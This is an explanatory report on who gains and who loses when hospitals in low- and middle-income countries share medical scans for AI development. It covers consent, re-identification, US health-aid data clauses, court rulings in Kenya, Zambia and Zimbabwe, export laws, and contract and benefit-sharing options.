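Suppose a foreign company gives the district hospital free archive software and in return copies its 20,000 chest X-rays. The table follows the copies.

| Stage | What happens | What the district can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The company stores the X-rays on its own servers | Control, because the hospital cannot see who uses the copies or call them back |
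| Labelling | The company hires readers in another country | Wages, and practice in designing labels |
| Research | A university abroad trains a model and publishes the results | Credit, and the skills that come from doing the analysis |
| Sale | A developer sells the software to hospitals in rich countries | Money, and the software itself if the price is too high |

If ten developers each pay the company $40,000 for the X-rays, it takes in $400,000. The hospital gets archive software worth $5,000 a year for five years, or $25,000 in total, which is about 6% of the company's revenue. A 20% share of that revenue would give the hospital $80,000. The company also has costs, including $40,000 to have every X-ray read once at the price assumed earlier.

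The hospital still gains from this deal, since its staff might otherwise have deleted the old X-rays when the disk filled up. Extraction can leave both sides better off than no deal. But the hospital probably had only one offer, and its bargaining position gets worse once the first copy leaves. Because data are nonrival, the company can sell the same X-rays repeatedly without going back to the hospital.

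### What one buyer of scans says it offers

Gradient Health, a for-profit start-up that sells AI developers access to de-identified scans, described its plans in an application to MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures. The application shows only what the company said about itself. Hospitals in developing countries would get a free picture archive and a share of revenue for each image customers use. Customers would have to offer any resulting software below market price to the hospital or imaging centre that supplied the data. The company reported a profit of more than $100,000 a year and hoped for $750,000 in 2022.

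These terms are better than the invented ones, but the application gives neither the hospital's percentage nor a price per scan. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the hospital's share would be comparable to that of a supplier in a rich country, as promised. Such contracts are seldom public.

Paying for each image used also puts risk on the hospital. If customers want only the 2,000 X-rays that show tuberculosis or a collapsed lung, the hospital earns nothing from the other 18,000. The discount would not help a clinic in the next district that has the same kinds of patients but supplied no data.

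It is also unclear who would get the money. The company's partner in Brazil, Telelaudo, interprets scans remotely for many hospitals. If Telelaudo counts as the source of the data, it could receive the revenue instead of the hospitals that took the scans. The application includes no promise of payment to patients.

### Consent and identification

Most patients whose scans end up in a dataset never agreed to their use. Ethics committees commonly waive consent for old scans without names, as they did for VinDr's chest X-rays. They also do this in rich countries, so a waiver alone doesn't distinguish extraction from ordinary research.

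A more troubling case comes from outside medicine. Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used an iris-scanning device to collect biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans. In 2025 a Kenyan court found that the project had broken the country's data protection law and ordered it to delete the data, according to *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026).

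Removing the name from a head scan does not always make it anonymous, because the scan may include the patient's face. Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (2019) reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from their MRI scans. Given photographs of the volunteers, face-recognition software picked the right scan for 70 of them (83%). In a later test with 157 volunteers, the team matched 97% of scans to photographs, and still matched 28% to 38% after running popular programs that remove the face. Both tests had a small pool of candidates, and someone searching millions of photographs would have many more chances to pick the wrong person.

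Software can link a chest X-ray to a patient even though the image shows no face. *Global healthcare fairness* (Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that can tell whether two chest X-rays show the same patient, even if they were taken years apart and disease has appeared in between. To learn the patient's name from a match, an attacker would also need another copy of the patient's X-ray with identifying details attached.

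Such copies do leak. In 2019 the German security company Greenbone found 590 medical image archives open to anyone on the internet, with records of more than 24 million patients in 52 countries. Seastedt and colleagues recount that Google once cancelled the release of a chest X-ray dataset after finding patient data still in some of the images.

Seastedt and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed this way. In 65 research papers, they found few reports of anyone identifying a patient from open health data. They also examined 186 American news stories about re-identification from 2016 to 2021, of which only 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. The search would probably have missed a case in Kampala, and someone who identified a patient for blackmail would not announce it. Still, researchers have shown that people can be identified from released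 scans, but so far there is no known victim, while hospitals' own insecure servers have exposed the data of millions of people.

### Credit, prices and wages

There is better evidence that foreigners often lead research on African patients. Mbaye and colleagues (2019) reviewed 1,182 laboratory studies of infectious diseases in Africa, of which 1,109 had at least one author based there. About half of these had an African first author, and 41% had an African last author, the position usually held by the senior researcher. These were not imaging studies, but the fetal ultrasound study followed the same pattern, with researchers in Barcelona leading it and clinicians from the African centres among the middle authors.

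Author order is a rough measure of harm. It matters more who chooses the question and who learns to do the work. The Harvard-led MAIDA programme, for example, left tuberculosis off its list of uses. By contrast, the Barcelona group later trained a model on computers in Algeria, Ghana and Uganda, which probably passed on some skills.

Unaffordable prices are a risk in medical imaging rather than a documented harm. The closest precedent is a vaccine dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that the government feared Indonesians could not afford. Google's eye software is a more encouraging example. Google trained it partly on photographs from three Indian eye hospitals, and its partners later promised free screenings in India and Thailand. But the free screenings could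 end, and the promise doesn't give those hospitals any say over the software.

Low pay for labelling is easier to document. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* (2019) visited an office in Bhubaneswar, India, where a worker marked growths in colonoscopy videos from a hospital on the other side of the world. Her employer, iMerit, paid typical workers $150 to $200 a month and took in $800 to $1,000 for each, so workers received 15% to 25% of the revenue. The rest had to cover offices, training and managers, and Metz noted that the pay was about average for local data-entry work. As this case shows, a poor country can supply cheap labour for imaging AI without supplying the patient data.

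Gradient Health wants to hire radiologists in Africa and South America as labellers, which would raise their incomes but could leave them less time for patients.

### What the US health agreements ask for

Governments also bargain over health data. After dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, the United States began offering countries new health agreements under its "America First" strategy. The agreements fund work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and recipients agree to spend more of their own money and to share data. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed by October 2026, 25 of them in Africa. The State Department has posted several of the main texts, but not the accompanying data-sharing agreements.

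Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examines seven of the main texts, all from Africa. Six require the country to negotiate a broad data-sharing arrangement. All seven give the United States access to data for audits, in most cases at up to 5% of health facilities. A country that refuses could lose its aid, which for Nigeria is as much as $1.8 billion. Most of the agreements last five to ten years, but Rwanda's lasts 25. The assessment covers what the texts allow and does not establish which data the United States has received.

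Separate agreements cover biological specimens and related data on diseases that could cause an epidemic. At least nine African countries have promised to send these within five days of a request, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026). The United States may pass them to as many as ten American organisations outside government, which the agreements don't name. If one of these organisations develops a treatment, the source country must pay for it and wait until American needs are met.

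These specimen terms closely fit the definition of extraction, because the source country loses control of the material and has no guarantee of benefiting from it. The health aid is a substantial return, but its size doesn't depend on what the specimens turn out to be worth. The country can also lose the aid if it refuses to send them.

Kenya's terms were milder. Ouma Oluga, a senior health ministry official, said that the United States had wanted a specimen-sharing agreement and Kenya had refused, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Under the data-sharing agreement, Kenya would provide aggregate figures and keep ownership of the data. But Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026) point out in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that Kenya would withhold information on individuals only "to the maximum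 extent practical".

Experts disagree about whether the United States could have used Kenyan data for other purposes, such as training AI. Munga and Mosero find no binding restriction on further use. Maleche and colleagues, who cite the agreement article by article, report that it expressly prohibits use beyond the agreed purposes, but they doubt that Kenya could check compliance. Their reading seems safer, though it means Kenya may be unable to enforce its right.

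None of these terms refers to medical images. The U.S. and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025) describes a hospital records system with clinical, laboratory, pharmacy and billing modules, but does not mention an imaging archive. Aggregate figures could include the number of chest X-rays a clinic took, but not the X-rays themselves.

The agreement could still have come to include images. The two governments had yet to list the data systems it would cover, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026), and an auditor checking a tuberculosis programme might ask to see X-rays. But there is no evidence that anyone has exported scans under these agreements.

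The framework also offered Kenya investment in data systems, which supporters of the supply-side view would want. The United States planned to spend $175 million on these systems, and Kenya intended to extend its records system from 1,500 health facilities to 8,000 by 2028. Hospitals could use such records to link scans to diagnoses.

### How Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe responded

Kenya signed its agreement in December 2025, with $1.6 billion from the United States and $850 million of its own. The High Court soon suspended the data sharing and then the whole agreement. On 8 December 2026 it declared both the framework and the data-sharing agreement void because the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). KELIN is a Kenyan legal organisation that Maleche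 directs, so it is not a neutral observer.

The petitioners had also objected to the data sharing itself. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of Kenya's argument that once data were abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them or oversee their use. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Court nullifies US$2.5b ‘America First’ health deal* (2026), the judge found the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional, and the government said it would comply but appeal. KELIN's account attributes the ruling on both documents to how the government made them. If that is right, Kenya might be able to sign similar terms after a proper public consultation.

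Zambia negotiated its health deal with the United States for ten months, although the US had paid for 84% of its HIV programme in 2024. *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes a leaked State Department memo that recommended being willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". The US also wanted better access to Zambia's minerals.

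In October 2026 Zambia signed a deal for about $1.5 billion in US health funding, which is now separate from the talks on minerals. Its health minister said the clauses on specimens and individual patient data had been removed. According to *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms* (Al Mouahidi, 2026), the remaining data exchange covers only what the two governments need to monitor the programmes. Public Citizen lists only an unsigned draft, so outsiders have to rely on the government's description of the signed terms.

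Zimbabwe rejected a $365 million offer, partly because of concerns about data and specimens. A government spokesperson complained that the country would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of getting the resulting products. According to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a Zimbabwean minister later said the Americans wanted private health data for medical research, which the US Embassy disputed.

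The American ambassador then announced that US-supported health programmes would close at the end of September 2026, according to The Zimbabwean's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). It is too early to know how many patients will lose care. Zambia's experience suggests that the data clauses were negotiable, but Zimbabwe's shows that a government may risk a lot by refusing them, and that a bad offer can harm patients even when their government rejects it.

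### Data colonialism and the case for sharing more

The Zimbabwean complaint about raw materials resembles an argument that media and technology scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies now take data from human life much as colonial powers took land and minerals. The companies treat the data as a resource that is free to take, and the profits go to whoever can process it. Couldry and Mejias call this data colonialism. They don't claim that it repeats the violence of historical colonialism, and they think it also affects people in rich countries. Their main examples are digital platforms rather than hospitals.

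The thesis fits the specimen agreements well and explains why a free archive can be a bad deal. It fits public imaging data less well, because Africa is nearly absent from the public datasets, while researchers everywhere can download X-rays of American patients. Companies may hold many African scans in private collections, but outsiders cannot count them.

The comparison with minerals is also limited because a hospital that sells a copy of an X-ray keeps the original, though it may lose the chance to bargain over later uses. The thesis is also little help in choosing between offers. A contract with a published revenue share and a right to withdraw is much better than one with neither, even if a company profits from both. Couldry and Mejias could reply that small improvements make an unjust system easier to accept, but a hospital director still has to decide which contract to sign.

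Seastedt and colleagues argue for sharing more data, although they are responding to privacy concerns rather than to Couldry and Mejias. They say that medical knowledge already comes mostly from patients in a few rich countries. Poorer countries would find stricter rules hardest to meet, so their patients would remain missing from the data and models would stay biased against them. The paper's contributors include researchers in Uganda, Nicaragua and the Philippines, and one who worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

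The Mayo Clinic team's test on Vietnamese patients and SonoBase's fetal measurements both depended on images that others had released, which is evidence that withholding data can hinder research.

The argument is weaker on why African patients are missing from datasets, since looser privacy rules would not give a hospital a scanner, an archive or a radiologist. The argument also assumes that people benefit once their data are included. Seastedt and colleagues' example of successful sharing is MIMIC, a collection of more than 50,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston that has led to thousands of publications. Boston's hospitals can afford the products of that research, but a Ugandan hospital might help make a model accurate for Ugandans and still be unable to buy it.

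Their case is therefore most convincing for a modest, well-labelled test set. A district hospital needs one anyway, and letting developers test their products on it could show which are safe for the hospital's patients. The case is least convincing for handing over an entire archive, which is worth far more to a company training a model and is much harder to get back.

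## Consent, ownership and a share of the returns

A hospital that lets outsiders use its scans can ask for money, a cheaper product, credit or training, and it can limit what they do with the images. What it should ask for depends partly on what the people who supply the data want.

### What researchers and communities ask for

Evertsz, Bull and Pratt (2023), in *What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research?*, reviewed 26 articles on how researchers, research participants, officials and others in LMICs see data sharing. Most of these people wanted authorship, or academic credit of equal value, when someone else publishes results from their data, and did not consider a line in the acknowledgements enough. Many researchers work in their own time and partly with their own money, and their careers depend on papers. They fear that if they have to release data early, better-equipped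 groups abroad will publish first.

They also asked for training, help with the cost of maintaining the data, and a period when only they could publish. They wanted communities to hear the results and to get access to products such as vaccines. Many considered fully open access harmful and preferred to have each request reviewed. Some wanted outsiders to work with local researchers to build the region's skills, while others preferred foreign collaborators for their skills and reputation.

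It is hard to give a dataset's creators authorship when hundreds of papers use it. Evertsz and colleagues suggest that funders and universities could instead count how many studies use the data a researcher has shared. This would suit a collection like VinDr much better than adding its creators to every paper.

The review found few views from South America or the Middle East, and 23 of its 26 articles had at least one author at an institution in a rich country. It also covers research data rather than scans from routine care, and patients' views matter more for routine scans. Seastedt and colleagues cite a study in which most patients were comfortable sharing health information with their own hospital but not with companies, and 70% wanted to see the results of studies that used their information. Patients in a rural district of Malawi may feel differently.

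### Sovereignty, storage and permission

These requests are mostly about authority. Rana and colleagues distinguish authority from local storage (data localisation) and from permission to use data (access). A hospital can have any one of the three without the others.

Where medical images are stored doesn't determine who controls them. If a foreign company installs a server in a Nairobi hospital and keeps the only administrator's password, the X-rays stay in Kenya, but the hospital can't decide who uses them. The Vietnamese company VinBigData set the terms for using its X-rays, even though they are on an American server. A doctor in Kampala who downloads X-rays from Boston has permission to use them but no authority over them. Even when images stay in local storage, a company can use federated learning to train a valuable model on them and take the model home.

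People who want local control disagree about what form it should take. According to Evertsz and colleagues, some prefer a custodian, who must weigh the interests of patients, researchers and the public. Others prefer ownership, which gives them a stronger basis for demanding credit or refusing a request.

Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023) calls health data "a strategic national asset" and makes a state body, the Digital Health Agency, custodian of all of it. One agency can bargain harder than hundreds of separate hospitals. But Rana and colleagues define sovereignty as authority held by the institutions closest to the patients, and by that definition the law moves some sovereignty away from hospitals.

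### Who decides, who enforces and what it costs

| Instrument | Who decides | Who enforces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for each study | Patient | Ethics committee, data regulator | Staff time, and the loss of patients nobody can reach |
| Broad consent to future research | Patient once, then a committee | Ethics committee, data regulator | Less staff time, but less control for patients |
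| Local custodianship | Hospital or public agency | Custodian, by refusing access | Data manager, storage and lawyers |
| Data trust | Independent trustees | Trustees and courts | Board, staff and lawyers |
| Non-commercial licence | Holder of the rights | The same holder, by suing | Detecting misuse, and lost local products |
| Access fee | Custodian | Custodian, before release | Users who cannot pay |
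| Royalty | Hospital and developer | Hospital, through audits and courts | Audits, and years of waiting |
| Guaranteed product price | Developer and hospital or ministry | Ministry, as a buyer | Some of the developer's revenue |
| Shared authorship | Research partners | Journals and funders | Time spent working together |
| Training | Research partners | Funder, by withholding money | Salaries and teachers' time |

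Consent is easiest to obtain while the patient is still at the hospital. If the district hospital telephoned 20,000 former patients for ten minutes each, the calls would take one clerk almost two years. Patients with working telephone numbers would probably be richer and live closer to town, so the dataset would become less representative. A form for new patients could ask separately about research and commercial use, a distinction that the patients in Seastedt and colleagues' example made.

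Kenyan law lets patients withdraw consent at any time by notifying the health care provider. Staff can then delete a patient's X-ray from the next version of a dataset, but a developer may already have trained a model on it. Consent forms should state whether withdrawal would also require retraining the model, which could be expensive.

A data trust gives the decision to independent trustees with a legal duty to the patients. This is useful when a hospital director needs money and might accept a bad offer. A trust that cost $30,000 a year would more than double the district hospital's $25,000 budget for a data manager and storage, but if twenty hospitals shared it, each would pay $1,500.

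Licences are cheaper, but the issuer has to detect a violation and then sue the user, perhaps abroad. Violations are hard to detect because people can seldom tell from a finished model which images its developers used. A non-commercial licence like the one on MIDAS's oral images also shuts out Indian start-ups, unless they can buy a separate commercial licence. Some conditions are easy for users to meet. For example, Seastedt and colleagues note that researchers who use MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care collection, must share the code they write.

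*Learning From International Comparators*, the study of national imaging platforms by England's health service, found that the Swedish and US platforms had clauses letting them revoke access. Sweden's clause was there in case new techniques made anonymous patients identifiable. Revoking access is easiest when users analyse images on the custodian's computers. If they have downloaded copies, the custodian has to trust them to delete the files.

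The same study recommends planning early for income, because money was a concern for every platform without a clear commercial model. One option it suggests is selling access to subsets of the data for testing, which a hospital can do without giving up its whole archive.

### One contract on three sets of terms

Suppose a developer wants the district hospital's 20,000 X-rays to train tuberculosis software. The hospital would spend $50,000 on preparing the images and paying lawyers. It can choose between

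- a one-off fee of $100,000,
- a royalty of 3% on sales abroad, or
- a price cap, under which public clinics in its country pay $0.20 per X-ray for ten years instead of $1.

If the product succeeds, over ten years the developer sells $10 million worth of readings abroad and the country's public clinics use the software on a million X-rays, 100,000 of them at the district hospital. If the product fails, nobody buys it. The table shows gains after the hospital's costs. The last column includes the hospital's own gain.

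| Terms | Hospital, if the product fails | Hospital, if it succeeds | All public clinics, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Royalty | −$50,000 | +$250,000 | +$250,000 |
| Price cap | −$50,000 | +$30,000 | +$750,000 |
| $50,000 fee and price cap | $0 | +$80,000 | +$800,000 |

The royalty brings in $300,000 before costs if the product succeeds, so on average it pays more than the fee only if the chance of success is above one in three. Most hospitals should probably want better odds than that, because they can't spread the risk over many contracts. The developer also reports its own sales, and checking them every year at $20,000 a time would cost $200,000 over the ten years, two thirds of the royalty.

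The price cap is always worse than the fee for the hospital, but it is better on average for the country's clinics as a whole if the chance of success is above one in eight. A health minister and a hospital director could therefore disagree about the contract, and the minister might have to compensate the hospital for accepting the cap.

The cap may cost the developer much less than $800,000. That figure is right only if the clinics would otherwise have paid $1 per X-ray. If they could afford only $0.20, the developer would lose no sales by agreeing to the cap and would gain $200,000 in revenue. The clinics would then benefit by getting the software at all, rather than by saving the amount in the table. But if serving them cost more than $0.20 per X-ray, the developer might agree to the price and then never offer the product there, so the contract would need to require the developer to supply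 and update the software.

The last row combines a fee that covers the hospital's costs with the cap. The hospital loses nothing if the product fails, and other clinics benefit if it succeeds. The $100,000 fee is still the safest choice for the hospital, because it leaves $50,000 after costs whether or not the product succeeds. A director who needs cash this year might prefer this fee, even though the other clinics would get nothing.

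### Exporting scans from Kenya, South Africa and India

The law may bar the hospital from signing any of these contracts. Kenya has the strictest rules of the three countries. According to Munga and Mosero, its Digital Health Act requires health data to stay in the country except under certain conditions, mainly when patients travel abroad for treatment. Regulations under the older Data Protection Act also require local servers unless the other country offers reciprocal protection. Removing patients' names may not avoid these rules, because the Digital Health Act counts anonymised records of individuals as health data.

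Enforcement is harder to judge. Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026) reports that the data regulator has handled over 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, about one for every 49 complaints. These figures don't show how many complaints were justified or how many concerned health.

Petitioners and judges applied the pressure in the dispute over the American health agreement. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal let the agreement go ahead while the case continued, because suspending it might interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). When the High Court struck the agreement down in December, the data regulator's office joined the attorney general in asking for a 30-day delay, KELIN reports. The judge refused. A state regulator may be a weak check on deals the state wants.

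South Africa allows personal information to be sent to a foreign recipient if a law, binding company rules or a contract protects it about as well as South African law does, according to acts.co.za's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013). Transfers are also allowed if the patient consents. New health regulations took effect in March 2026, but Fasken's *Health Data Under the Microscope* (2026) lists insurers, medical schemes, pension funds and employers among those covered, and not hospitals, which still have to follow the general Act. Breaking the Act can lead to a fine of up to 10 million rand, more than half a million US dollars.

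South Africa's final regulations dropped a draft requirement to notify people when their health information is sent abroad, so a patient might never learn that a scan has left the country. Some transfers may still need prior authorisation, according to IT-Online.

India's new rules are the most permissive. They allow transfers abroad unless the central government sets conditions or restrictions, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. The government can also require large data holders to keep certain categories of data in India, according to CNBC-TV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025). But the rule on transfers and another that exempts some research from the Act don't take effect until 13 May 2027, according to Mynd Solution.

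The Indian and South African rules concern personal data, so a developer could argue that they don't apply to X-rays without identifying details. The export rules in all three countries cover privacy and control, not payment, so a hospital can comply with every one of them and still sell its archive for far too little.

### What the African Union and the WHO have agreed

African governments want common rules, but progress has been slow. In February 2026 the African Union's heads of state endorsed a health agenda that includes data sovereignty. They encouraged member states to sign a data-sharing agreement with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the Union's health agency, and to connect to its central data repository, according to Africa CDC (2026).

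They also called for faster adoption of a "forthcoming" framework on health data. That framework appears to be late, since Africa CDC had planned to present it for endorsement at the same summit, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*. Slow ratification has also limited the effect of the Union's older data protection convention, according to CIPESA's *Towards Regulation of App Based Health Data in Africa*. Governments that don't want to wait can choose which parts to adapt from a model law described in Transform Health's *Health Data Governance Factsheet* (2026).

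Africa CDC also wants a say in bilateral deals. Its head, Jean Kaseya, objected when the agency was asked to join negotiations over the American health agreements only as an observer, according to HealthTimes' *Africa CDC defends health data sovereignty* (2026). A continental agency could help small countries resist bad terms. But a central repository moves some control further from the hospitals, and its stated purpose is to track epidemics, not to develop imaging AI.

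The WHO has gone furthest on benefit sharing for pathogens. Its proposed system for sharing samples and genetic data has explicit provisions on how the countries that supply them would benefit, as Munga and Mosero note. WHO Africa's *Vision 2035* is less specific, describing country ownership and fair partnership as terms on which health ministers now negotiate. Neither includes guidance on what hospitals should charge for X-ray data.

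The pathogen system may be hard to apply to medical scans. During an outbreak, a country may have the only samples of a new virus, and vaccine makers need them. But a developer who can't get chest X-rays from one country can usually find some elsewhere.

### The South-South Data Commons

Rana and colleagues propose that LMICs combine several of these instruments in a South-South Data Commons. Nobody has built it yet. It would have three parts:

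- **Common grading.** India's MIDAS programme would extend its grading system to other kinds of data, and the Indian agencies behind MIDAS would maintain it together with an African partner.
- **Distributed custodians.** Hospitals would keep control of consent, ethics approval and their data. Separate research institutes or laboratories would grade the datasets and test models, and national platforms would publish the results.
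- **Payment for performance.** Public buyers would pay developers partly according to how well their models do on high-grade datasets.

Rana and colleagues expect developers to invest in larger and more varied datasets so that their products earn these payments. One advantage is that a developer could compare datasets without inspecting each one, if a Gold grade meant the same in Ghana as in India. Another is that testers would not need to see patients' records. Rana and colleagues cite a project in which outside evaluators audited eye-disease software through encrypted uploads.

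#### Who would pay

Suppose a ministry buys 500,000 readings a year at $1 each and holds back 20% of the payment until the software passes a local test. The developer then has $100,000 at stake, but none of this money goes to the hospital that built the test set. A developer who paid to enlarge the test set would also help its competitors, which is the same public-good problem that keeps hospitals from releasing data. The developer might prefer to pay only for the kinds of images its own software reads well.

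A more direct solution is to charge developers for each test. Five developers paying $10,000 each would cover the $42,000 cost of the district hospital's archive test set. But a small country might not attract five developers, and someone would have to pay for the dataset before the first one arrived, so a grant would still be necessary at the start.

Rana and colleagues' main precedent is an English award programme that, they write, releases its final funds only when a product meets accuracy and fairness targets on held-out images from a national COVID-19 database. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021), the source they cite, describes using held-out images to check products before the health service buys them, not to decide when to release funds, so the precedent needs a better source.

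The English database's training images came disproportionately from the Midlands and included very few children. Patients were assigned at random to the training or held-out set, so the held-out set probably has similar gaps. A developer paid by its software's average score on such a set would have little reason to make the software work for children.

#### Gaming the grades and the tests

Hospitals would have reasons to make their datasets look better than they are. For example, they could raise the technical quality score by discarding blurred X-rays. An auditor could catch this by comparing the dataset with a random sample from the hospital's X-ray log.

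Developers could keep submitting software until a version passed by luck. Suppose the software must detect at least 90% of the 139 tuberculosis cases in the district hospital's test set, and its true sensitivity is 85%. It would pass about 3.5% of the time. If the developer submitted ten versions with independent errors, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. Real versions would share many of their errors, so the chance would be lower, but a limit on attempts is still sensible.

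Chance can also hurt honest developers, because software with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would fail this test about half the time. The ministry could use a larger test set or pay on a sliding scale, so that one missed case doesn't decide whether the developer gets $100,000. The ministry would also need new patients every year, because developers gradually learn what is in a fixed test set. Rana and colleagues say MIDAS already plans maintenance releases in which experts score new images.

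#### Weak enforcement

The Commons would have no court of its own, so a grading body could withdraw a grade but couldn't make a foreign company delete its copies of the data or pay royalties. Weak enforcement already worries researchers in LMICs, and Evertsz and colleagues list unenforceable agreements as a barrier to fair sharing.

Withholding payment is a stronger sanction because the ministry already has the money. It works only if ministries respect the test results when a cheaper or politically favoured product fails. The testers must also be independent of the people they grade, but the Indian agencies that would help maintain the rubric also produce datasets.

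Differences in national law are another obstacle. Rana and colleagues want members to recognise each other's privacy protections so that they can exchange de-identified data, but Kenya's storage rules would make that difficult. Rana and colleagues also suggest a more modest arrangement, in which members share descriptions, audits and test results instead of raw data. A Kenyan hospital could probably join on those terms much sooner.

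### When developers choose easier data

Every condition placed on a dataset makes it less attractive to developers. Suppose the district's X-rays would add $110,000 to a developer's expected profit, before the hospital's fee and $20,000 in legal costs. If the hospital charged $100,000, the developer would expect to lose $10,000, so it would train on free American images instead. If the hospital charged $80,000, the developer would expect to gain $10,000, and the hospital would gain $30,000 after its own costs. Asking for the higher fee protects the hospital's X-rays, but the hospital earns nothing and the software may work less well for its patients.

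Seastedt and colleagues fear this outcome, particularly for poor countries. There is little evidence on how often developers walk away. VinDr's popularity suggests that a short standard agreement helps, but the dataset's size and labels probably matter too.

Loose terms can also reduce the supply of usable data. Evertsz and colleagues warn that researchers who have to share data without enough support may release files nobody can use. A hospital that expects something in return has a better reason to check its labels and answer users' questions.

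Hospitals could avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on the same minimum terms. But developers could still use free images from rich countries, and for many tasks a few dozen local images may be enough to adapt a model trained on the free ones. A single hospital's training data therefore gives it little bargaining power, unless the data covers a disease or a group of patients that other datasets lack.

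Test data and purchasing power are harder to replace than training data. A developer can train its software in Boston, but it can't find out how well the software works in the district without data from the district's patients. The hospital could let developers test quickly under a standard agreement without sharing the rest of its archive. The health ministry could then buy a product only if the developer tests it locally and accepts a price cap, which would give developers a reason to do both.
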